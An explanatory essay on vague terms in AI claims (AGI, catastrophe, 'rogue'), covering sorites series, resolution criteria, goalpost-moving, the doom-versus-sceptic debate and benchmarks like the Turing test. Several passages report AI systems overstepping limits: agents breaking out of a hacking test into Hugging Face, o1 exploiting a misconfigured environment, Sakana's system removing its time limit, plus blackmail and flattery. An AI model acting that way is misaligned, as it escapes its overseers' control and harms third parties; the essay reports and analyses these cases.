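# Vague Terms in Claims about AI: AGI, Catastrophe and Disempowerment

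## Vague terms and testable claims

A vague term is a word with no settled boundary. It clearly applies to some things and clearly doesn't apply to others, but there are cases in between that even a speaker who knows the language and all the facts cannot decide. "Tall", "bald" and "heap" are the textbook examples. Much of the public argument about artificial intelligence depends on such words. The best known is "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a machine whose abilities roughly match a human's in breadth and level. The phrase spread because of a book title. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he was editing a volume on powerful AI, thought his working title "Real AI" too controversial, and settled for a suggestion from the researcher Shane Legg. "Catastrophe" is also vague, as is "disempowerment", people's loss of the ability to steer their own lives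 or their collective future. People attach dates, probabilities and money to these words, so somebody eventually has to decide whether the event happened.

Suppose that in 2026 Ines predicts "AGI by 2030" and Paul bets against her. In early 2031 they read the same test results and agree that the best system at the end of 2030 reliably did 92 percent of the mental tasks that professionals do. They also agree on which tasks make up the other 8 percent, what the system costs to run and how often it needs help. Ines says AGI arrived. Paul says a system that still fails at about one in twelve professional tasks is not general. More tests would not change either one's mind, because they already agree about what the system can do and disagree only about whether that counts as AGI.

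In 2023, a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, the two sides in the debate that followed largely agreed on what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, also attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI dates to differences of definition, though it allows that some of the disputes are about facts.

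### Borderline cases and the sorites series

The machine that Ines and Paul are arguing about is a borderline case of "AGI", meaning that the term neither clearly applies to it nor clearly fails to apply, even for someone who knows all the relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* separates relative borderline cases from absolute ones. A boy who looks borderline obese may be only a relative case, because the doubt may go away once his mother works out his body mass index. An absolute borderline case is one that no possible method of inquiry could settle. If Ines and Paul had seen only a few demonstrations, their question would be at least partly one that more evidence could answer. But they have every result, so the doubt that remains is of the absolute kind.

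The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described such cases in a 1902 dictionary entry, and his account fits Ines well. He held that a statement is vague when, for some possible situations, it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker would have taken her words to include them if she had considered them. The uncertainty arises because her habits of language were indeterminate. When Ines said "AGI" in 2026, she had no 92-percent machine in mind, and probably no disposition to classify one either way.

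People can be too quick to dismiss a dispute as merely verbal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asking where a snake's tail begins, which sounds unanswerable until someone points out that the tail starts where the rib cage ends. Disputes about AGI also involve many unmeasured facts, such as whether a high test score carries over to ordinary work, and people who call the whole dispute verbal will stop measuring too early.

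Borderline cases also come in rows. Imagine 1,001 AI systems, numbered from 0 to 1,000, such that system *n* reliably does *n*/10 percent of professional cognitive tasks. System 0 does none of them and system 1,000 does them all. Each system does a tenth of a percentage point more than the one before it. This is a sorites series, from the Greek *soros*, "heap", after the ancient puzzle about how many grains make one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) sets three conditions for such a series: the items lie in order along a dimension that decides whether the word applies, neighbours differ only slightly, and the word is true at one end and false at the other. A short argument then leads to trouble:

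- System 0 is not AGI.
- If system *n* is not AGI, then system *n* + 1, which does a tenth of a percentage point more, is not AGI either.
- Therefore system 1,000 is not AGI.

The conclusion is absurd, since system 1,000 does everything on the list. The first premise is hard to deny and the logic is ordinary, so the second premise seems false. But if it is false, somewhere in the row a system that is not AGI comes right before one that is, and it is hard to believe that one extra task in a thousand makes that difference. Theories of vagueness differ on how to resolve this problem.

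In the "forced march", an informal version of the puzzle, a competent speaker walks along the series and has to give a verdict at every step. A run of software releases puts the public in a similar position, though more slowly. Someone who said "not AGI" of the last release, and who sees that the new one is only slightly better, has a reason to say it again, and can have the same reason at every later release. The argument also works in reverse. Someone who already calls the newest system AGI has the same kind of reason to call its predecessor AGI, then the one before that, and eventually a pocket calculator.

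### Ambiguity, underspecification and change of meaning

In everyday speech, people call any unclear remark "vague". But remarks can be unclear in different ways, which need different fixes, and the term "AGI" is unclear in several of them.

A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, illustrated how this differs from vagueness with invented predicates of numbers. A number is "nice1" if it is greater than 15 and not nice1 if it is less than 13. The definition doesn't settle the numbers in between, so the meaning of "nice1" is under-determined, which makes it vague. "Nice2" is ambiguous because its meaning is over-determined. It has two complete definitions, "greater than 15" and "greater than 14". "Nice3" means only "greater than 15". It is very general, since it covers infinitely many numbers, but it isn't vague, because it has a sharp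 border.

"AGI" has behaved like nice2 inside a single company. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, sets the two senses side by side. OpenAI's Charter, which the company first published in April 2018, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company's agreement with Microsoft, according to press reports of December 2024, tied AGI to systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion. A system could meet either condition without the other. (The contract sense seems to have lost its purpose in April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that revenue-share payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".)

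A speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which sense she meant, but she can't settle a borderline case that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "child", which nobody can make literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it, because that exact concept is not among the word's existing meanings. Similarly, Paul can't settle whether a system was AGI by announcing in 2031 that he had always meant 95 percent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science does classify vagueness as a form of ambiguity, but one whose readings are very close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm", unlike the two readings of "bat". Even on that classification, picking one of the close readings after the event looks like an excuse, while explaining which "bat" one meant does not.

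Underspecification is the lack of a stated test. Aguilera Briones finds at least three details missing from the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) raises the same objection to "human-level", which has no standard distribution of tasks, no agreed way of adding abilities together and no fixed budget of resources. Supplying the missing details helps a great deal but usually leaves some vagueness, just as "tall for an eighteenth-century French man" still has borderline cases. For example, people could still disagree about what counts as matching in "matches the median tax accountant on last year's returns, with internet access".

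Meanings also change over time, though rarely as abruptly as in September 2026, when the US president ordered a new name for AI (Walker, 2026, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*). The executive order, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes, directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". It gives the new term the old one's meaning in US law, which is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans have set. Among AI researchers, "superintelligence" had meant a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every domain. In the order's sense, a 2024 forecast of "superintelligence by 2027" was already true when the forecaster made it. Reading an old claim in the sense its words had at the time avoids this problem. That may take some care in future, because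 the order also calls for proposals on whether to widen or replace the legal definition.

### Why AGI is harder to bound than "tall"

Whether someone is tall depends only on their height. Speakers may not know where tallness starts, but they can put any group of people in order, so the only open question is where to set the cutoff. The sorites series of AI systems was just as easy to order because every system was measured by a single percentage.

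AGI has no single dimension of that kind. A system can have breadth (how many sorts of task it handles), level (how well it does them), reliability (how often it succeeds) and autonomy (how long it works without help), and these need not rise together. D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, study the problem through the word "healthy". Bill has excellent muscles and joints and a mediocre heart. Suzy's muscles and joints are somewhat worse than his. Suppose there is a long series of Suzys, each with a slightly better heart than the last. The first Suzy is not as healthy as Bill and the final one is, but no single step seems to change the answer. So a sorites series can be built for the comparison "at least as healthy as", as well as for "healthy" itself.

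People need a rule for combining the dimensions, and the word's ordinary meaning allows several. Suppose one AI system scores 95 for breadth and 60 for reliability, and another scores 70 and 95. The second system has the higher plain average, 82.5 to 77.5. If breadth counts three times as much as reliability, the first system scores higher, 86.25 to 76.25. No further fact about the systems would settle which is nearer to AGI. Some philosophers conclude that in such cases neither thing is at least as healthy, or as general, as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden prefer to say that one of them is, but that it is indeterminate which. On either view, "AGI" raises a problem that "tall" does not, because there is no agreed scale on which to place a cutoff.

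Published scores for general intelligence already depend on the rule used to combine different abilities. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports a 2025 scheme that divides general intelligence into ten domains and gave GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. Both models scored very unevenly across the domains, with a serious deficit in long-term memory. GPT-5's 57 percent is the sum of its domain scores, and a rule based on its weakest domain would have put it far lower. Combining dimensions is harder still when they use different kinds of scale. Reliability is a percentage, while autonomy may be only a ranking, in which the distances between ranks have no meaning. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* draws on a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which shows that natural conditions for combining such scales contradict each other.

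### A worked example

Everything in this example is invented, and none of its numbers is an estimate. Let X be the percentage of professional cognitive tasks that the best AI system does reliably at the end of 2030. Assume a fixed list of tasks and a fixed standard for "reliably", so that once 2030 is over nobody disputes the value of X. A forecaster in 2026 has these credences, a credence being a person's degree of confidence in a statement on a scale from 0 to 1:

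- P(X ≥ 80) = 0.60
- P(X ≥ 90) = 0.35
- P(X ≥ 95) = 0.20

Careful speakers of English could acceptably start applying "AGI" at a threshold of 80, 90 or 95 on the scale. The thresholds are weighted by how well they fit the way people use the word, with 0.2 for 80, 0.5 for 90 and 0.3 for 95. Subtracting the credences for neighbouring thresholds gives the chance that X lands in each band.

| Value of X | Probability | AGI if the threshold is 80? | If it is 90? | If it is 95? |
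|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 80 | 0.40 | no | no | no |
| 80 to just under 90 | 0.25 | yes | no | no |
| 90 to just under 95 | 0.15 | yes | yes | no |
| 95 or more | 0.20 | yes | yes | yes |

Ines and Paul's machine, with X = 92, is in the third row and will be the standard borderline case from here on. Ines was right under two of the acceptable thresholds, and Paul was right under the third. The second and third rows have a combined probability of 0.40, so the forecaster should expect a 40% chance of ending up in an argument like theirs.

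The example simplifies by combining breadth, level, reliability and autonomy into one number, and by giving the borderline region exact limits at 80 and 95. In ordinary language those limits are also vague, just as twilight has no exact start.

### What a testable claim needs

A claim is testable if someone can describe, in advance, an outcome that would count against it. Popper (1957) gave the classic statement of this idea in *Science*, where he held that a good scientific theory forbids certain things to happen, and the more it forbids, the better it is. His example was Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of stars near it. If observers at an eclipse had found no shift, that would have refuted the theory. He contrasted this prediction with the prophecies of astrologers, who worded them so vaguely that hardly any event could count against them.

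By this standard, "AGI by 2030" is more testable than an astrologer's prophecy. If X is 60, the claim is false on every acceptable threshold, and Ines has to pay. Popper allowed for degrees of testability, which are needed to assess a vague forecast like this one. A low value of X would refute the claim, but a value between 80 and 95 would not settle it, because each side could point to an acceptable use of "AGI" on which it won.

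A resolution criterion closes the gap. It is a rule, stated beforehand, for deciding whether a forecast or bet came true. If Ines and Paul had written "AGI counts as achieved if X is 90 or more" in 2026, Ines would have won with X at 92. If they had written 95 instead, Paul would have won. Either rule would have settled the bet without showing where AGI really begins.

The vague sentence has some use even without a criterion. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that a listener who learns that somebody is tall doesn't learn an exact height, but considers greater heights more probable than before. Similarly, a listener who trusts Ines can respond to "AGI by 2030" by considering high values of X more probable. It is harder to say how much more probable. The forecaster in the example would put 0.60 on AGI with the threshold at 80 and 0.20 with the threshold at 95. A listener who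 hears only one of those probabilities, without its threshold, cannot tell whether the forecaster expects very capable machines or sets a low threshold for "AGI".

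## How a claim survives any outcome

Ines and Paul never wrote down a threshold, so each of them is free to name one in 2031. Vague claims usually survive this way. Once the outcome is known, the speaker picks an acceptable reading of the vague term under which the claim was true.

Ines can say she was right whenever X is 80 or more, because she can say that she meant 80. Under the credences in the worked example, the probability of that is 0.60. Paul can say he was right whenever X is below 95, which has a probability of 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. They can both say they were right if X falls in the borderline region, which has a probability of 0.40.

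| When they choose the threshold | Ines can claim to be right | Paul can claim to be right | Both can |
|---|---|---|---|
| beforehand, at 80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| beforehand, at 90 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| beforehand, at 95 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| afterwards | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With a threshold fixed beforehand, the two chances add up to 1, because somebody has to lose. When Ines and Paul choose afterwards, the chances add up to 1.40, because both of them count the borderline outcomes as wins. (Paul does better than Ines only because this forecaster thinks very high values of X unlikely.)

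This vagueness can mislead listeners. Suppose somebody hears in 2031 that Ines was right about AGI, and pictures a machine that does at least 95 percent of professional tasks. Ines would have claimed success at 80 percent or more, which had a probability of 0.60, but the probability of 95 percent or more was only 0.20. On these numbers, the listener's picture would be wrong two times out of three.

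This can happen without anyone being dishonest. When Ines asks herself in 2031 what she meant, she has no definite meaning to remember, and she can easily find a reading on which she was right.

Critics have the same freedom, so an old prediction can look right or wrong depending on who revisits it. Someone who dislikes Ines can hold her to 95, which gives a 0.80 probability that she turns out wrong, and someone who dislikes Paul can hold him to 80, which gives a 0.60 probability that he does.

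### Names for the evasion

Philosophers and forecasters have named several ways of rescuing a claim when events go against it. Popper called one the "conventionalist stratagem". His example was the Marxist theory of history, which in its early forms made testable predictions about the coming revolution. When those predictions failed, he said, Marx's followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. Popper thought that such a rescue is always possible, but that the theory loses its scientific standing as a result. The rescue doesn't require a vague word, since a speaker can add a condition afterwards instead. An AI forecaster does this when she explains, after a disappointing year, that her date had assumed no shortage of chips.

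Flew (1975), in *Thinking About Thinking*, imagined a Scot who reads about a sex crime in Brighton and declares that no Scotsman would do such a thing. The next day he reads about a worse case in Aberdeen and decides that no *true* Scotsman would. The added word protects the claim because it has no content of its own, so nobody can check who is a true Scotsman. "Really" often protects claims about AI in the same way, though not always. Astral Codex Ten's *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* discusses an automated "AI scientist" from the Japanese start-up Sakana, which removed the time limit that its makers had set. The post argues that the system wasn't really trying to get more resources, and gives a reason that readers can check. The coding tool works by showing a language model an error message and asking for a fix, and the error message was that time had run out.

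Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* (1976) sets a version of the problem in a mathematics class. The class is discussing Euler's rule that in any polyhedron the corners minus the edges plus the faces equal 2. For a cube, that is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. One pupil then presents a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside it, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Another objects that this is a monster, not a polyhedron, and offers a definition that excludes it. Lakatos called this monster-barring. Its opposite is concept-stretching, which means widening a word to include the awkward case. Nobody had settled beforehand whether hollow cubes were polyhedra, so each pupil can accuse the other of changing the meaning.

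Both moves followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some commentators denied that the agents had gone "rogue", which their opponents could call monster-barring. By contrast, according to VUB, a university in Brussels, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spoke of three successive "AI civilisations" among the agents, which stretches the word "civilisation" a long way.

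*The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (Shackel, 2005) compares switching between two readings of a claim to defending a medieval castle. The bailey is pleasant land that is hard to defend, and the motte is a cramped stone tower that is easy to defend. A speaker makes the stronger claim (the bailey), retreats to the weaker one (the motte) when challenged, and returns to the stronger one when the critics leave. Ines would be doing this if she told investors that AGI will do anybody's job, told a critic that she meant only good scores on professional tests, and then repeated the first version to investors.

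Tetlock and Gardner (2015), in *Superforecasting*, complain of "vague verbiage" in forecasts. Their best example is Steve Ballmer, then head of Microsoft, who said in 2007 that there was no chance of the iPhone getting "any significant market share". He was talking about all mobile phones, not just smartphones, and guessed that Apple might get 2 or 3 percent. By 2013 it had roughly 6 percent of worldwide phone sales. That is more than he expected, but he never said how much would be "significant", so nobody can show how wrong he was. It was mostly his critics who chose how to read the claim, and people still quote it as one of the worst technology forecasts ever made. Readers could likewise choose how to read "AI will soon write most code", since "most" could refer to lines, hours of work or commercial value.

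### The charge against predictions of doom

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that if companies keep training AI roughly as they do now, the resulting systems will have preferences very unlike ours. It also argues that once these systems are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of satisfying those preferences. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say that no evidence could disprove this theory. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work.

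Barnett and colleagues ask what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about the weaker AI systems that already exist. They agree that demanding a murderous superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. But millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies have trained chatbots to sound friendly, so friendliness is little evidence of what goes on inside. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office of planning to poison everybody. They also accuse the pair of saying, whenever new evidence seems to challenge the theory, that the theory was compatible with it all along. Either the pair are reinterpreting their old claims, or the claims were always loose enough to fit any evidence.

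Much of the dispute is over the word "alien". The book's online appendix lists six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of alien drives, among them a Claude model that resorted to blackmail, a Grok model that called itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots that flattered their users or fed their delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is distinctly human, since Hitler was a person. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. answers with stranger cases, such as a version of ChatGPT that became obsessed with spirals and had users post messages about them. But neither side gives a test for an alien drive. People have done nearly everything, from flattery to genocide, so a "human drives" theory is compatible with almost any misbehaviour, and Barnett and colleagues don't describe a behaviour that would count against it.

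One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* suggested that a superintelligence's preferences needn't be alien to be dangerous, only different from everyone else's. Another objected that this may be a good argument but isn't the one Yudkowsky and Soares make. He was right to distinguish the two. If defenders say "alien" in the book and "different" in the debate, they are using what Shackel called a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a strong claim but defends a weaker one when challenged.

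*'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024) gives the best general answer to the charge that a claim is unfalsifiable. In it, Yudkowsky imagines a spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Every investor who withdrew money after two years has received 144 percent of their investment. The spokesman calls it pure observation that future investors will get the same return, and dismisses talk of fraud as unfalsifiable because the critic can't say when the scheme will collapse. But honesty and fraud explain the past payments equally well, and only a theory of how such businesses work can decide between them. He adds that a single toss can refute the claim that a coin always lands heads but not the claim that it is fair, and that this is no reason to believe that every coin in the street always lands heads.

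This shows that a claim can be sound even though no single observation would refute it. But the fair-coin theory gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1 in 1,024, so anyone who saw ten heads would have good reason to prefer the other theory. Yudkowsky's critic of the Ponzi scheme can also give a probability, such as a 50 percent chance of collapse within two years. A theory of AI doom would be just as respectable if it assigned probabilities to what happens along the way, such as how often models will sabotage their own tests by a given year. Barnett and colleagues are asking for something like this.

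A different reply is that the evidence can't exist yet. S.K. points out that no current model could survive without people or take over from them, so even a hostile one would gain nothing by trying. The post *When is "unfalsifiable implies false" incorrect* compares this to the position of people who live in an underground bunker and know nothing of the outside world. They see things fall but never see two objects attract each other. Newton's theory of gravity would seem to them a needlessly odd way of saying that things fall, but it would still be true. The comparison does show that a theory can be true when the people considering it can't test it, but it doesn't give them a reason to believe the theory. Participants in the forum discussion say there are other reasons to believe the claims about AI, because structural arguments about training and incentives are also evidence.

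The rival theory has a similar gap. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to keep AI safe as engineers made cars and planes safe, by fixing faults in one version after another. As evidence, they cite the improvement in how well models obey their users from GPT-1 to GPT-5, but Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect obedient chatbots at this stage. The two theories lead to different expectations once systems can resist control in some circumstances but not in others. Barnett and colleagues expect that stage, but they don't say what would have to go wrong in it for them to give up their view. They seem right to complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory lacks interim predictions, but this doesn't show that the theory is false, and they should make some themselves.

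### The charge against sceptics

People who worry about AI complain that sceptics can always describe the latest incident as nothing special. According to Astral Codex Ten, it was easy in 2010 to say what a dangerous AI would do. It would lie to users to achieve its goals, do things its makers hadn't programmed, edit its own code or hack its way out of a test. By 2024 AI systems had done all of these in some form. In one test, OpenAI asked its o1 model to hack into a protected file, but the testers had set the task up wrongly and the file was out of reach. The model got into a misconfigured part of the system and started a new test environment that contained what it needed.

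The post admits that this was rather dull, because the testers had asked for hacking, hadn't ruled out hacking the testers, and had left a way to do it. It also admits that people were right not to declare intelligence solved in the 1960s because of ELIZA, a simple chatbot that played a therapist. But every incident looks dull once somebody explains it. This resembles the forced march along a sorites series, in which each case is only slightly more alarming than the last one everybody agreed to ignore.

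Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the Hugging Face attack the first publicly known case of autonomous AI agents designing and carrying out an attack of this kind, and Haggstrom, in *Going rogue*, calls it the clearest warning shot so far. Sceptics mostly accepted that it had happened but disputed the word "rogue". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practice, and that talk of autonomy or intent excuses the company. Bode, in *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, quotes Oli Buckley, a professor at Loughborough University, who says that the models had no agenda of their own, but took their objective too far in an environment that rewarded successful break-ins.

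If a badly built test caused the behaviour, the remedy is to build better tests and hold the company responsible. The writer Maarten Boudry separates two senses of "goal". An AI agent may pursue a complicated task over a long period without any stake in its own survival, whereas an evolved creature carries its drive for self-preservation into every situation. An AI with that drive would resist shutdown whatever its task, which is a different danger. Sceptics also have a reason to be strict about dramatic words. Lawfare uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims, so that a warning about a product's power also advertises it.

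Still, Buckley's description is close to what the worriers had predicted. They had warned about systems that pursue a given goal by means nobody authorised, whether or not those systems hate humanity. OpenAI had written that when o1's goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources and reached it in an unexpected way. The sceptics' claim that "AI won't go rogue" survived July 2026 if it meant that AI won't form its own agenda, but failed if it meant that AI won't break into strangers' computers without instructions to do so. A sceptic who had only ever said "rogue" can choose either reading, just as Paul can choose 95. Bode also stresses that the agents were clumsy, repeated themselves and didn't cover their tracks, but they still broke in.

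OpenAI had defined a different word, "critical", before the incident. The April 2025 version of its safety framework describes a critical level of cyber capability, at which a model with tools can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws of every severity. Platformer reports that safety experts took the incident as a sign that the models had reached this level. People can dispute that too, but they have to argue from what the agents did and the existing definition.

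### When a standard can fairly change

Sometimes the old standard really was a bad one. Suppose that Ines and Paul had agreed in 2026 on 90 percent of a fixed list of tasks, and that in 2031 somebody discovers that the system had seen the answers during training. It would be silly to keep using that list. Popper allowed scientists to change a definition when the change was useful, provided that they treated the result as a new theory and tested it afresh. For claims about AI, a change of standard looks legitimate if it meets four conditions:

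1. Someone has shown that the old test was a bad proxy, meaning a poor stand-in for the property people cared about, on grounds other than dislike of the result.
2. The speaker announces the new standard before the next result comes in.
3. The new standard applies to every side's evidence.
4. The old forecast still gets its score on the old terms.

Under the fourth condition, Paul pays Ines for the first bet unless its terms covered leaked answers. He also insists on a better list for the next bet.

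A dispute about GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is a good test case. MIRI's writers had long argued that it is hard to get an AI to do what people want, partly because human values are so complicated. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a genie told to get your mother out of a building throws her out of it. GPT-4 usually does what people mean, and it answers moral questions sensibly. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, concluded that part of the problem had proved easier than MIRI expected and that its researchers should say so. MIRI's researchers replied that the hard part had always been making an AI *care* about human values, and that they had never doubted it would understand them. Barnett accepts that they never doubted this, but says they had also thought it would be hard to produce something people could consult that ranks outcomes about as well as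 an ordinary person does. He quotes Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

MIRI's side does fairly well on the first condition. One reply to Barnett was that a short program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. Others answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a language model's knowledge could be part of the system that needs guidance. The phone comparison is open to dispute, but whether it is sound does not depend on how GPT-4 scored.

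The second condition is only partly met. MIRI's emphasis on caring has been on record since at least 2023, so it wasn't invented in response to a later model. But a standard also needs an outcome that would count against the speaker. One participant who shared MIRI's view named such an outcome, but only for himself. He would change his mind somewhat if developers, without relying on extra filters, made models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules.

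The third condition causes more trouble. If a chatbot's friendly behaviour is weak evidence of its motives, its blackmail and flattery should be weak evidence too, yet the appendix to the 2025 book cites them as evidence. The best defence is that companies train for friendliness and try to train blackmail out, so blackmail that appears anyway is more informative. This defence works for blackmail but badly for flattery, which S.K. attributes to a reward that favoured it.

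One MIRI researcher judged an old expectation by its original terms when he conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected such good language ability so early, and he called this an update to some of their models of AI. Yudkowsky and Barnett reached no such agreement about the difficulty of specifying values. Yudkowsky said that he had kept prediction and preference apart in his mind since 1996, Barnett said that this didn't answer what he had written, and there was no resolution criterion from 2016 to settle the dispute. Barnett offered to set one for the future. He expected AI to soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do, and he invited anyone who doubted this to agree on a precise version of the question and bet against him.

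## The AI effect and rising standards for intelligence

People complained about moving standards long before anyone made that complaint about MIRI. Writers on AI use the term "AI effect" for the way people tend to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this in *Machines Who Think* as an "odd paradox", in which AI researchers lose credit for every problem they solve and are left with the ones they haven't. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they call it just computation.

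The best-known version of the AI effect is a joke that Douglas Hofstadter, in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". *Why We Keep Moving the Goalposts on Artificial Intelligence* (Gustafson, Goldberg and Gustafson, 2024) quotes Tesler as saying "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Hofstadter's wording is about the label "AI", which route-finding software can lose without anybody changing their mind about intelligence. The other wording is about intelligence itself, and if it were literally true, no machine could ever be intelligent. Gustafson and colleagues also report a poll in which Americans were reluctant to call everyday technologies AI. That poll concerns only the label, and a single poll can't show that people used to call those technologies AI and then stopped.

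Some of the change has a fairly innocent explanation. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) points out that once calculators made perfect arithmetic available to everybody, people valued it less in each other, and it became less common in intelligence tests. The same may be happening to spelling and general knowledge. But people can stop admiring an ability without having discovered that it never needed intelligence. A child who can multiply four-digit numbers in her head is just as clever as she would have been in 1950, even if the skill is now less useful.

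### Chess

*Gödel, Escher, Bach* also predicts that no program that only played chess would ever be able to beat everyone. Hofstadter thought a program that good would have to be generally intelligent, and might turn down a game with the words "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." This claim was testable because a program that could beat everyone at chess and do nothing else would disprove it.

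IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996 and a match against him in May 1997, examining up to 200 million positions a second. After the 1996 match, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He said Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but a machine could play chess without deep thinking, just as it can fly without flapping its wings.

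To keep his old view of chess, Hofstadter would have had to accept that Deep Blue was generally intelligent, which would have been absurd because it couldn't play draughts. He was right to change his mind about what chess requires, and he admitted that he had been wrong. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", complained that as soon as something works "no one calls it AI anymore", but he also dismissed Deep Blue as a brute-force machine with no deep understanding of the game. Evidently someone can believe in the AI effect and still think that chess isn't an example of it.

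The writer Fred Reed objected that if he beat the world chess champion, people would consider him very bright. They would have good reason to, because people who are very good at chess can usually do many other difficult things, none of which Deep Blue could do.

### The Turing test

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed an "imitation game" in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that in about fifty years a machine would play well enough that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes.

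Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people recruited through the website Prolific. Each questioner talked to a human and an AI system at the same time for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. The researchers told some of the models to act as an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang and does not know much about the world. They also included ELIZA, the 1960s chatbot, to check that the questioners were paying attention. They analysed 1,023 games. The table shows how often questioners picked the machine as the human.

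| System | Overall | Prolific workers | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 76% | 69% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 65% | 45% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | 47% | 26% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 42% | 28% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 27% | 18% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 25% | 17% |

Jones and Bergen count a system as passing if questioners can't reliably tell it from a person, meaning its score is not significantly below 50 percent. Both models passed with the persona, and GPT-4.5 did better than the real humans. Without the persona, both models passed with Prolific workers but failed with undergraduates, who may have identified them by asking about campus life. Turing's 30 percent threshold would give the same results, but it looks low, since ELIZA came within three points of it among Prolific workers.

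Jones and Bergen reported that a machine had passed the Turing test, but argued that the test directly measures humanlikeness, and intelligence at most indirectly. Their data support this. Questioners tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games and made small talk in 61 percent. Some of their most accurate verdicts came from noticing that a witness didn't know something, which suggested a human, so a machine that showed everything it could do would have revealed that it was a machine.

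This looks like the AI effect, but doubts about the Turing test are much older than the result. Jones and Bergen trace the worry that human judges are too easily impressed back to 1964. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up the next line. He argued that it would pass the test with no more intelligence than a jukebox. Critics who already agreed with him could reject the 2025 result without changing their standard.

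### Abstract puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of visual puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet wanted to test how well a system picks up a new rule, as opposed to how much it has memorised. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with far more computing power. ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, followed in March 2025. A leading model scored 3 percent on it that May, and the best score was about 95 percent by September 2026. By then there was already an ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, in which the player gets a small game without instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal. (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7 or 99.9 percent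 on it, depending on the software around the model.)

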